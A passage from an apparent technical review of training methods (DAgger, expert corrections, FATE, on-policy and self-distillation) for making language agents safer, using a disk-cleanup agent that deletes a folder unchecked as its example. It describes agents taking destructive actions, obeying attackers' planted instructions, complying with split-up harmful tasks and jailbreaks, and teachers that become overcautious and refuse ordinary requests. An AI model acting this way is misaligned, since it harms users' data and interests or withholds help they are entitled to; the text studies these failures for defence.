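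As with the folder checks, low failure rates add up over a run. An agent that gives in to 3% of temptations and meets ten in a run will misbehave at least once in about 26% of runs, if it is as careful at the tenth temptation as at the first. To test that assumption, researchers would need to run agents trained on rewritten data on long tasks and record when each failure occurs.

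## Having a teacher correct the agent's own runs

In DAgger, a teacher labels the agent's own runs, including its mistakes, so the agent can learn what to do after a mistake. It can't learn this from edited records, because the editor has removed the mistakes.

### DAgger on the disk task

For the disk agent, the algorithm by Ross and colleagues would go like this:

1. The teacher cleans up a number of full disks in sandboxes, and the first student trains on the teacher's runs.
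2. The student cleans up fresh disks alone. In one run, it deletes "old-runs" at turn 6 without looking inside.
3. The teacher goes through this run and gives its own action for each turn. At turn 6, it would list the folder's contents. At turn 7, where the history includes the deletion, it would stop, tell the user and look for a backup.
4. The developer adds these labels to the data from all earlier rounds and trains a new student on everything.
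5. The new student cleans up more disks, and steps 3 and 4 repeat. At the end, the developer keeps the student that did best in validation.

The sandbox executes the student's actions, never the teacher's labels, so every tool output is genuine and fits the action before it. A teacher that sees only the history up to each turn can't use hindsight. DAgger therefore avoids two of the main defects of edited records.

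The teacher can also execute some turns itself. In round i, the policy that produces the runs is

μᵢ = βᵢ · q + (1 − βᵢ) · πᵢ

where q is the teacher, πᵢ is the current student, and βᵢ is the teacher's share of the turns. In the first round β is 1, which gives ordinary demonstrations. The guarantee that errors grow only linearly requires the average of β to approach zero as the rounds continue. Setting β to zero from the second round on often worked best.

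Ross and colleagues' experiments show why the student's own runs help. In one, a program learned by copying a human player to steer a kart around a track floating in space. With demonstrations alone, more data didn't help, because most laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a student trained on its demonstrations often got stuck right in front of one. DAgger's students learned to free themselves because they had been stuck in earlier rounds and the expert had labeled those moments.

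Letting the expert act now and then helped slightly in Mario Bros. Students covered an average distance of 3,030 when the expert's share of the actions halved each round and 2,980 when they acted alone from the second round on. Ross and colleagues suggest that the students acting alone produced too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place. DAgger's benefit also depends on how much a mistake changes what the student sees next. In handwriting recognition, where a mistake changes only what the student sees as the previous letter when it predicts the next one, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

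### Two ways to share a run

A weak language agent may make mistakes so early in a long task that most of the teacher's labels are for situations where the task can no longer be completed. Two adaptations of DAgger address this by having the teacher carry out part of each run.

Li and colleagues trained coding agents with a turn-by-turn version, in which a random draw before each turn decides whether the student or the teacher acts. The teacher's action becomes the training target either way. Even in the late rounds, when the teacher executes 60% of turns, the student executes all five turns in a given five-turn stretch only about 1% of the time. The teacher's share averages 72% over five rounds, far from the zero that the theory requires.

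In the other version, the student works until a random turn, the software rewrites the history in the teacher's format, and the teacher completes the task. The teacher isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns. Lauffer and colleagues call the resulting runs on-policy expert corrections. Only the teacher's turns count in the training loss. Li and colleagues tested a similar version in which the teacher also labels the student's turns.

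The effect on the disk agent depends on when the teacher takes over. If the teacher takes over at turn 6 or earlier, the student learns how to avoid the deletion. If it takes over at turn 7, the student learns how to respond to a deletion, but in Lauffer and colleagues' version turn 6 gets no label.

Because the teacher finishes the task, an automatic test can check the result, and developers can discard failed runs. But when the agent has caused irreversible harm, this filter could discard useful runs. If success means that the user's data survive, every run with a deleted folder fails, so the filter removes the runs in which the teacher honestly reports the loss. Developers would need to judge those runs by another standard, such as whether the user learned about the deletion promptly.

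### Results when the teacher finishes the run

Lauffer and colleagues trained two students, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, to fix software bugs, a task that can take up to 80 turns. Both had already trained on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the larger student's teacher. The smaller student had a cheaper teacher, an open 32-billion-parameter model. The teacher took over from the student at a random turn from 0 to 30, with each turn equally likely.

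They kept a run only if the final code passed all the tests. They also removed runs in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or used file-reading commands at least 20 times in a row, since some runs passed the tests despite such loops.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, training on corrected runs improved scores over training on full expert runs by a relative 14% for the smaller student and 13% for the larger one. The larger student's figure appears to compare a model trained on 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs, which scored 39.0%, with one trained on 2,000 full expert runs, which scored about 34.4%. The difference is 23 tasks. If the two sets of results were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that because both models attempted the same tasks.

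| Further training of the 32B student | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |
| Corrected runs without masking the student's turns | 31.8% |

The best result came from a mix of corrected runs and full expert runs, and a mix also did better than either kind alone in early experiments. A likely reason is that corrected runs contain few examples of a good start, since the student usually makes the first turns.

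Leaving the student's turns in the loss removed almost all of the gain, even though every run had passed its tests. Training the 32B student only on its own successful runs also made it much worse. For the 7B student, masking its turns made no difference, but removing the repetition filter lowered its score on a smaller set of issues from 17% to 11%.

The result for the larger student matters for edited records because the steps that the editor leaves alone are often the agent's own. A developer who doesn't mask those steps may lose the benefit of the edits, since a coding agent's own turns contain the habits that the teacher is supposed to correct. This is consistent with the finding that a student's own chat answers help preserve its abilities, because those answers were unrelated to the behavior that the researchers wanted to change.

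It is less clear that the corrected runs taught the student to recover from mistakes. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failures. Of the failed runs in which the agent never submitted a solution, 50.0% were stuck in a loop after training on 3,000 full expert runs, and 51.9% after training on the equal mix. When the switch happened also had little effect, with only eight tasks between the highest and lowest scores. With equal numbers of runs, the scores were 31.0% for switches at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30.

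### Results when student and teacher take turns

Li and colleagues compared both versions with SFT, on-policy distillation and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several attempts at the same task against each other. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. The table shows the share of tasks solved on two test sets, one with 100 held-out tasks from SWE-Gym, which also supplied the training tasks, and one with 466 from SWE-bench Verified.

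| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench | 8B, SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 8.0% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| SFT on teacher's runs | 15.0% | 22.9% | 12.0% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0% | 23.4% | 16.0% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 16.0% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 17.0% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 29.8% |

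Mixing turn by turn was best in every column. On SWE-bench Verified, it beat on-policy distillation by 18 tasks with the smaller student and 17 with the larger one. On the held-out SWE-Gym tasks, the margins were only one and three tasks, respectively.

The methods trained on different data. SFT used the 684 teacher runs that passed their tests, while the mixed methods collected 512 runs in each of five rounds and kept any that ended in a valid submission, whether or not it worked. GRPO used only 293 tasks, so its low scores are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. A comparison at matched sample sizes for the 4B student is some evidence that the amount of data does not fully explain the gap between SFT and mixing. On a subset of 100 SWE-bench tasks, turn-by-turn mixing reached 26%, while SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

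The analysis of covariate shift is consistent with this. The student's divergence from the teacher on its own rollouts rose again late in SFT, but not with either mixed method. After about 3,000 training samples, divergence was still near 0.126 with on-policy distillation but had reached 0.10 with both mixed methods. Li and colleagues attribute the higher divergence with on-policy distillation to the weak student's early runs, which often fail and leave the teacher little useful to correct. The small number of SFT runs makes overfitting a more likely cause of the late rise in SFT.

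Both studies measure skill at fixing software. An agent can delete something important while fixing a bug, and the final code may still pass its tests.

### An agent that repairs its own failures

FATE, the method by Yin and colleagues, applies a similar idea to safety but doesn't use a stronger teacher. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and automatic checks score each run for security, task completion, needless refusal and valid use of tools. For each failed run, the agent sees the task, the run and the scores, and writes eight corrected versions.

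Yin and colleagues then execute each version from the original starting state and score it again. They discard versions that fall below a minimum on any score except security. From the rest, they keep only those on the Pareto front, meaning no other version is at least as good on all four scores and better on at least one. They train the agent on a selection of these with SFT. In a second stage, the agent writes new repairs, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. They run the whole procedure twice.

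After this training, Qwen3-8B followed an attacker's planted instructions in 54.0% of held-out AgentDojo tasks, down from 81.2%. On AgentHarm, it complied with 12.5% of harmful requests, down from 71.9%. It also completed 83.6% of ordinary tasks, up from 74.2%, so it had not become safer just by refusing more. Results for four other models of similar size were comparable. But an agent that obeys attackers more than half the time is still unsafe, and a tool filter that required no training reduced successful attacks almost as much, to 55.2%.

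The table shows what happened when Yin and colleagues changed parts of the method.

| Version | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentHarm: harmful compliance | AgentHarm: valid refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
| Full method | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% | 81.2% |
| Repairs not scored again | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
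| No score for needless refusal | 55.8% | 30.2% | 15.6% | 73.4% |
| No Pareto selection | 58.6% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 71.9% |
| No reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% | 75.0% |
| Security score only | 55.2% | 28.6% | 14.1% | 70.3% |
| Training on the failed runs themselves | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| Repairs by a stronger external model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% | 73.4% |

Checking the repairs mattered most. Without this second scoring, harmful compliance more than doubled. Selecting repairs for security alone made the agent almost as safe as the full method did, but the agent completed far fewer tasks under attack. The four figures for unscored repairs warrant some caution, because they are identical to those for a version with a quarter of the usual checking budget.

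The last row comes closest to testing whether repairs should come from the agent itself. The agent's own repairs did slightly better than the stronger model's. However, it is unclear whether the run with the stronger model's repairs also included the reinforcement learning stage. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with the version that lacks this stage, and the source of the repairs would hardly matter because those two rows are nearly the same.

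The second stage, reinforcement learning, also uses the repair prompt with its failed run and scores, so it too trains the agent to write repairs instead of doing the task directly. Performance improved on held-out tasks, though, so some of the safe behavior does carry over to ordinary use.

Yin and colleagues don't test removing this extra information from the training prompt. Removing it would make training more like actual use, but the agent would learn to act on knowledge it doesn't have, which is the problem of hindsight.

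FATE is also closer to rewritten demonstrations than to DAgger in that each repair starts from a clean environment. A repaired disk run would leave "old-runs" intact, so the agent would get no practice at acting after deleting the folder.

### Safe actions for the agent's own histories

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* keeps the agent's history and supplies a safe next action, much as DAgger does for a single turn. It deals with users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. In one example, a user has the agent write one function that returns a delete command and another that returns the disk's root directory, then asks it to combine the two and run the result.

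The researchers needed safe actions to pair with the agent's histories at that last request. They got them by giving the same model the whole harmful task in plain words, which made the danger easier to recognize, and keeping the answers that refused and ended the run. The final training set had only 36 of these examples, plus 20 harmless ones to preserve normal behavior. The researchers used it to train a small add-on, leaving the agent's own weights unchanged. The add-on reads the history before each action and passes eight extra vectors to the model.

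The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in free-running tests, before and after training. All the training examples involved file-system tasks, so the middle column covers tools the add-on was not trained on.

| Model | All split-up tasks | Split-up tasks with unseen tools | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.2% → 5.5% | 59.0% → 6.1% | 20.7% → 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.2% → 0.0% | 41.0% → 0.0% | 17.1% → 11.8% |
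| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.8% → 7.9% | 63.4% → 6.8% | 4.1% → 3.5% |

The add-on caused no needless refusals in 50 harmless tasks. It also remained effective when the researchers lengthened the history by inserting up to eight harmless requests before the harmful one. Between 6.7% and 10% of attacks succeeded in this test, which had only 30 tasks.

These results are strong evidence that safe actions learned on a few of the agent's own histories can carry over to full runs. When the trained Qwen model continued from fixed histories, it refused or stopped safely in 94.6% of cases. In full runs on the split-up tasks, it stopped before doing harm in 90.7% of cases. The two tests used different sets of tasks, but the gap between their results was not large.

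However, the safe action was always to refuse and stop, so the agent never had to continue from an unfamiliar history after making the right choice. This may be why the add-on helped less on AgentDojo, where the user's request is legitimate and the agent should ignore the attacker and carry on. The disk agent also has to carry on, protecting the folder while still freeing up space. The researchers also didn't compare these histories with ones written by another model, so we can't tell how much using the agent's own histories helped.

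### The cost of labels

Having a teacher label every turn takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues' five rounds of 512 runs would require about 100,000 labels if each run lasted 40 turns. At one minute per label, this would take a person about 1,700 hours. Using a model as the teacher costs much less than paying a person. Unlike on-policy distillation, DAgger needs only the teacher's text, not its probabilities, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose provider doesn't release them.

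Lauffer and colleagues' version applies the labels only to the student's turns. FATE doesn't need a teacher, but it does need many checked attempts. After training with one repair per failure, 63.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 54.0% with eight repairs and 53.2% with sixteen.

For safety, a developer might ask the expert to label only the turns where the agent is about to delete, overwrite or send something. Most of the disk agent's turns only measure or list, and labeling them would do little to make it more cautious. Labeling only the risky turns would miss some mistakes that start earlier, such as when the agent lists the wrong directory and later relies on the result.

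### Letting the agent make dangerous mistakes

DAgger works only if the student is allowed to make mistakes. In the racing game, the software put a fallen kart back on the track. A developer can similarly restore a disk from a copy, but nobody can take back an email or a payment, so agents that send them need to train in a simulation. The student then learns from simulated consequences, which may be wrong.

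Having the teacher execute most turns makes collection safer, but if those turns are chosen at random, the student can still execute dangerous ones. Suppose the student always wants to delete "old-runs" at turn 6, and the teacher executes 60% of turns. In a round of 512 runs that all reach this point, the student will delete the folder about 205 times. A developer could instead have the teacher take over only when a safety check flags the student's action. This would prevent most of the damage, but it would also remove the histories in which damage has occurred. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* has the same gap, because its researchers dropped the histories in which the harm had already happened.

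One compromise is to block dangerous actions wherever they would have real effects and allow them in a smaller number of sandboxed runs. The blocked runs would teach the agent to avoid the deletion, and the sandboxed runs would teach it what to do afterward. None of these studies tests this combination.

### When the teacher meets an unfamiliar history

DAgger also assumes that the teacher can choose the right action wherever the student ends up. This was nearly true in Mario Bros., because the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the results of any action. A language model acting as the teacher has neither ability. It may give poor advice 29 turns into a student's confused run, even if it handles its own, more orderly runs well.

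Lauffer and colleagues' data provide weak evidence of this. Their main training tasks came from Claude's own published runs, which showed that a language model could solve them. When Claude took over from the 32B student, only 62.3% of the runs succeeded. Part of the shortfall is chance, since solving a task once doesn't mean solving it every time, but some of it may come from the student's poor start.

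The teacher may even copy the student's carelessness. Many language models make more errors when their history already contains errors, and Lauffer and colleagues show the teacher the student's turns as if the teacher had written them. Telling the teacher that a weaker agent wrote those turns might help, but they did not test this. Their filter at least removes runs that the teacher failed to rescue. Li and colleagues have less protection, because they train on the teacher's label at every turn of any run that ends in a valid submission, without checking whether following the label would have helped.

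A developer can test a teacher before using it. For the disk agent, the developer could collect a hundred histories in which the student has just deleted a folder without checking, and count how often the teacher's next action is to stop and tell the user. If the teacher usually goes on to the next folder, a student trained on its labels will learn to do the same.

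## On-policy distillation from a safe teacher

A teacher in DAgger has to write its own action for every turn it labels. In on-policy distillation, the teacher writes nothing and only scores the student's text. For the disk agent, one round goes like this:

1. The student cleans up a full disk in a sandbox. The software stores the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the run and computes its own probability for each of those tokens, given the student's history up to that point.
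3. Each token's score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

The updated student then cleans up another disk. The score at each point, averaged over what the student might write, is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so the updates bring the student closer to the teacher on histories the student itself produces.

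Thinking Machines built its version on two methods from 2023. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimizes reverse KL on the student's own text. Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), by Agarwal and colleagues, also allows other divergences and training text from other sources.

### One token at turn 6

Suppose the student's next token will start either a delete command or a folder listing. The student gives the deletion a probability of 60% and the listing 40%, while a safe teacher gives them 1% and 99%. The scores are

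Deletion: log 0.01 − log 0.60 = −4.09

Listing: log 0.99 − log 0.40 = 0.91

The average score is 0.6 · (−4.09) + 0.4 · 0.91 = −2.09, so the reverse KL is 2.09. A network computes its probabilities from one adjustable number per token, called a logit. The average update lowers the deletion's logit by 1.2 times the step size and raises the listing's by the same amount. With a step size of 0.5, this update reduces the probability of deletion from 60% to 31%.

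Unlike SFT on an edited record, this training penalizes the deletion directly, but only in runs where the student writes the delete command. If that happens in one run out of a hundred, the other 99 give the trainer no evidence of the danger. Comparing the two models' full distributions at turn 6 reduces this dependence on chance, because the comparison includes the delete command every time the student reaches that turn, even if it writes something else.

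Thinking Machines score each token without considering the tokens after it, because including them didn't improve results. In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong. The training penalizes the phrases that lead to the error but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it. Similarly, if the disk agent writes "old-runs is only a cache", a teacher that treats this claim as true may assign the delete command a high probability. The training then works only if the teacher assigned a low probability to the claim itself.

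### Cost compared with reinforcement learning

Distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning because the teacher needs only one pass over the text and the student can train on unfinished runs.

Thinking Machines quotes results from the Qwen3 team. After off-policy distillation, a model scored 55.0% on the AIME'24 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. These GPU hours presumably exclude training the teacher.

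In their own experiment, Thinking Machines raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. They estimate that reaching the same score with more SFT would take 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the teacher's answers already exist. For that estimate, they extrapolated the SFT results from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

### The student as its own teacher

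A developer who has no safer model can use the student itself as the teacher, with safety instructions in its prompt. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call their version OPSA in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model that is given a safety text before each harmful request. The student gets only the request, both in training and in use, so it has to learn to behave as if the text were there. For harmless requests, the teacher gets a different text that encourages it to help. The information hidden from the student is a general rule, so it should do less harm than an editor's knowledge of how a run ended.

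The method depends on how much the safety text changes the teacher's behavior. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding the text turns the model's unsafe answer into a safe one. They generated 30 candidate texts and chose the one with the highest rate. To check this criterion, they trained three models with three texts each, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. For every model, a higher flip rate led to a less harmful student. A single model would show this order by chance one time in six, so the agreement across all three is more convincing.

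Measuring the flip rate requires no training, so a developer could do it for the disk agent in advance. The rate would be the share of runs in which a rule such as "look inside a folder before you delete it" makes the agent check a folder it would otherwise have deleted unchecked. If no rule has this effect, the agent can't learn to check folders from this kind of teacher.

### Comparisons with SFT

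Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with SFT on two sets of answers. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the SafeChain answers, and the student wrote the ThinkSafe answers under an instruction to refuse harmful requests. In each cell below, the first number is a safety score, which is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusals of harmless requests. The second number is the average score on reasoning and coding tests.

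| Model | Before training | SFT on SafeChain | SFT on ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 71.0 / 39.1 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 79.3 / 84.3 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

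Replacing the larger model's answers with the student's own raised the safety score by 11.2 points on average, and moving from there to on-policy training added another 4.0. So SFT on the student's own answers gave most of the safety improvement. For reasoning, the on-policy step added 3.0 points, compared with 1.0 from replacing the answers.

Other things changed along with the move to on-policy training. Fu and colleagues searched for a good safety text for OPSA but appear to have run ThinkSafe with its original instruction. OPSA also learns from the teacher's full distribution, through an equal mix of forward and reverse KL, while SFT learns from one sampled answer.

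One of their jailbreak tests, the prefilling attack, resembles the situation of an agent that has already made a mistake. The attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and the model has to continue. All five models resisted these attacks better when trained with OPSA than with ThinkSafe. For R1-Distill-1.5B, 3.6% of the attacks succeeded with OPSA and 14.3% with ThinkSafe. But three of the five models did worse with OPSA against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps revising the prompt.

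In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety survives later training on something else. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned from safety material throughout pretraining, which made its safety durable but left it weak at other tasks. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, was an ordinary model of the same size. Once safety training was complete, they trained each model on grade-school mathematics and measured how often it complied with harmful requests before and after the mathematics training.

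| Model | Harmful answers before mathematics training | Harmful answers after it | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
| Student, off-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5 |
| Student, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |
| Student, on-policy distillation from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1 |
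| SafeLM with ordinary safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |

A test right after the safety training would have shown almost no difference between off-policy and on-policy distillation from SafeLM. After the mathematics training, the off-policy student was only 1.3 points less safe overall than the student with ordinary safety training, and it was safer on two of the four safety tests. That difference is less reliable than the finding that off-policy distillation gave no lasting protection.

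Shang and colleagues used forward KL for off-policy distillation and reverse KL for on-policy distillation, so the source of the text may not explain the whole difference. On-policy distillation from an ordinary safety-trained teacher didn't help, so the choice of teacher mattered too. The method also worked on larger students from another model family, though less well. After the mathematics training, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers was 11.9% with the method and 16.7% with ordinary safety training. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the advantage disappeared when at least 20% of the later training data was harmful.

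Changing the student's prompt can also create the gap between student and teacher, as in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026). For example, the student might see a question along with a user's claim that a wrong answer is right, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, sees only the question. Minimizing the reverse KL from the teacher then trains the student to ignore the claim. The SFT version instead trains the student on the teacher's answers to the question without the claim.

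Averaged over three models, the rate at which students adopted the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with SFT and to 8.1% with on-policy training. For jailbreaks, the teacher receives the harmful request without its disguise. Both methods stopped nearly all attacks from a fixed set. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each model. Against the SFT versions, these attackers succeeded on about 12% of harmful requests for Qwen3-4B and about 4% for Qwen3-8B. After on-policy training, the rates were 0% and 1%. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives a worse average for SFT than its results section does.

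Their third test is closer to the disk agent's problem, because the request is harmless and the danger is easy to overlook. For example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. In training, the teacher's prompt includes the fact that small children shouldn't eat cherry tomatoes uncut, and the student must learn to mention the hazard unprompted. The test used facts from different areas of safety. On-policy training beat SFT on two of three models and matched it on the third.

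On-policy training also damaged other abilities less than SFT did. SFT against sycophancy lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. After SFT against jailbreaks, the same model scored below 10% on all three tests. A drop that large may reflect a problem with SFT in that setup, since the other models' scores fell less.

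SFT sometimes produces the safer model. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) compared plain self-distillation with SFT on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 carefully selected safety examples. The table gives the average share of safe answers to harmful requests, followed by the share of harmless requests refused.

| Model | SFT on STAR-1 | Plain self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.3% / 22.8% | 83.5% / 6.8% |
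| Qwen3-4B | 92.8% / 13.2% | 94.2% / 4.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.0% / 29.2% | 75.6% / 5.4% |

SFT made two of the three models safer, but all three refused harmless requests far more often. A developer who cares mainly about preventing harm might still prefer SFT.

### Teachers that become too cautious

Safety instructions can also make the teacher a poor example for the student. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, gave the teacher a constitution, a set of principles about what is risky and how to respond. The student, Qwen3-VL-4B, which answers questions about images, became safer but much less helpful. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why many people consider them abusive, while the trained model began by refusing to help.

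The student's answers shared very few words with the constitution, so it wasn't copying phrases from it. Wen and colleagues found that the constitution itself made the teacher's answers shorter, more cautious and less varied. Reverse KL then made the problem worse, because it heavily penalizes the student for writing anything the teacher rarely would, including long explanations. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was unsure of the next token preserved most of the helpfulness but lost most of the safety gain.

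In their remedy, COPSD, Wen and colleagues fine-tune the teacher before distillation, with the constitution in its prompt. For general requests, the teacher trains on the original model's own answers. For safety requests, it trains on stronger models' safe answers, rewritten by the original model. Wen and colleagues sample these rewrites to match the original model's usual length. In the first two columns below, 50 means judges liked the answers as much as the original model's. The last column is an absolute safety score on VLGuard, another set of image questions.

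| Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | VLGuard safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Distillation with the constitution | 64.5 | 25.0 | 91.7 |
| The same, with some forward KL | 50.8 | 45.9 | 73.9 |
| COPSD | 77.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

COPSD restored helpfulness, though part of the gain may come from the stronger models' answers, which plain distillation didn't use. It also lost about half of the improvement on VLGuard. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher for five passes over the data instead of two, the student's safety win rate fell from 77.8 to 55.7.

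If the teacher is over-cautious, an agent that cleans up disks might learn to ask before deleting each temporary file. It would pass a test that counts unchecked deletions but be little help to a user who needs to free up space.

### Answers that the teacher cannot rescue

A safe teacher may not stay safe when it continues an answer that began unsafely. Liu and colleagues let an untrained student write the first part of an answer to a harmful request, then had a teacher with safety instructions in its prompt finish it. The share of answers that ended up safe, which they call the teacher rescue rate, dropped sharply as the student's part got longer.

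Some of this drop is automatic because the judge reads the whole answer. If the student has already given the harmful details, nothing the teacher adds can make the answer safe. The teacher's advice to stop would still be worth learning, just as the disk agent can still learn to report a deletion it can't undo. A low rescue rate can therefore mean that the teacher gives bad advice or that good advice comes too late.

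Liu and colleagues cap the student's training answers at 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens, choosing the longest cap at which the rescue rate is at least 75%. In their main example, the cap rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens after 50 training steps, as the beginnings of the student's answers became safer.

They also train on only a few tokens. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence, but 71% of those tokens were unrelated to safety. Many reflected differences in style caused by the safety prompt. So an AI judge compiles a list of word changes that matter for safety, such as from "make" to "check" or from "The" to "Wait", and the trainer ignores all other tokens. The table shows the effect of both remedies on Qwen3-1.7B.

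| Version | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning | Tokens trained on per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-distillation | 83.5% | 6.8% | 60.5 | 654 |
| Adaptive length only | 86.1% | 6.8% | 60.5 | 473 |
| Selected tokens only | 89.2% | 7.4% | 61.2 | 9 |
| Both | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7 | 7 |

Selecting tokens helped more than limiting length. A fixed limit of 512 tokens already gave 85.1% safe answers, and adjusting the limit during training added only about one point. For an agent, the selection would need a different word list. A list based on refusals could easily discard the crucial change in the disk run, from a delete command to a listing command, as an ordinary difference in wording.

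### Agents that drift away from their teacher

All the safety results in this section come from single answers. Fu and colleagues compared the original Qwen3-0.6B with its safety-prompted copy on harmful requests, and the gap between the two was largest in the first 10 tokens of the answer and had shrunk by the 30th. A disk agent's dangerous token may come thousands of tokens into a run, long after the safety instructions and after several careless steps. Chat results don't show whether the teacher would still give that token a low probability.

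Two studies apply on-policy distillation to agents, but they measure how many tasks or problems the agents solve, not how safely they act. In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on household tasks in ALFWorld. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters showed growing KL divergence from the teacher during training, and their success rate fell almost to zero. Larger students learned, but their divergence rose with each turn of a run. Wang and colleagues don't establish whether the students were failing to copy good advice or the teacher's predictions had become uncertain. This matters because the noisy-expert theorem favors on-policy learning only if the teacher's advice stays mostly good wherever the student ends up.

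Their remedy is to start with short practice runs and lengthen them. In one version, the student acts only for the first turn or so, and the limit rises by one turn every two training steps. In the other, the software replays most of a successful teacher run and the student finishes it, taking over earlier as training proceeds. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had trained on these tasks and solved 85.7% of them.

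| Student | SFT | Plain on-policy distillation | Student starts, runs get longer | Student finishes teacher's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 75.4% | 82.1% | 86.4% |

Qwen3-1.7B, which had collapsed to 0.3% with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, reached about 24–25% with either version. Qwen3-4B, which had not collapsed, gained less than 2 points on average across three benchmarks at the best settings. The remedy therefore matters most when the student is much weaker than its teacher.

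Both versions delay the student's practice with its own mistakes. A disk agent that finishes the teacher's runs would start from histories without careless steps, and would face the results of its own early choices only near the end of training. Keeping runs on track can still be worth the delay. Turn-by-turn DAgger, in which the teacher carries out many of the turns, did better than on-policy distillation on software tasks.

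Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SOD*, keep the full runs but give some steps less weight. Their agents solve mathematics, science and programming problems with the help of a Python tool. After a wrong tool call, the student's divergence from the teacher rose quickly, and the teacher's own predictions became less certain. For each step k, they compute dₖ, the average absolute difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the student's tokens. The weight of the step then simplifies to roughly

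wₖ = d₁ / dₖ

with a cap slightly above 1. If the divergence is three times as large as in the first step, the step counts a third as much. The weight recovers if the student gets back on track.

Trained using SOD with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 36.3 for plain on-policy distillation and 25.9 for SFT. SOD also rewards correct answers. With that reward but equal weights for all steps, the model scored 34.7, so the weighting added about 8 points. Ignoring every step after the first tool error gave 31.9, which is worse than weighting all steps equally. The steps after a mistake are evidently still worth training on, which supports keeping them in safety data as well.

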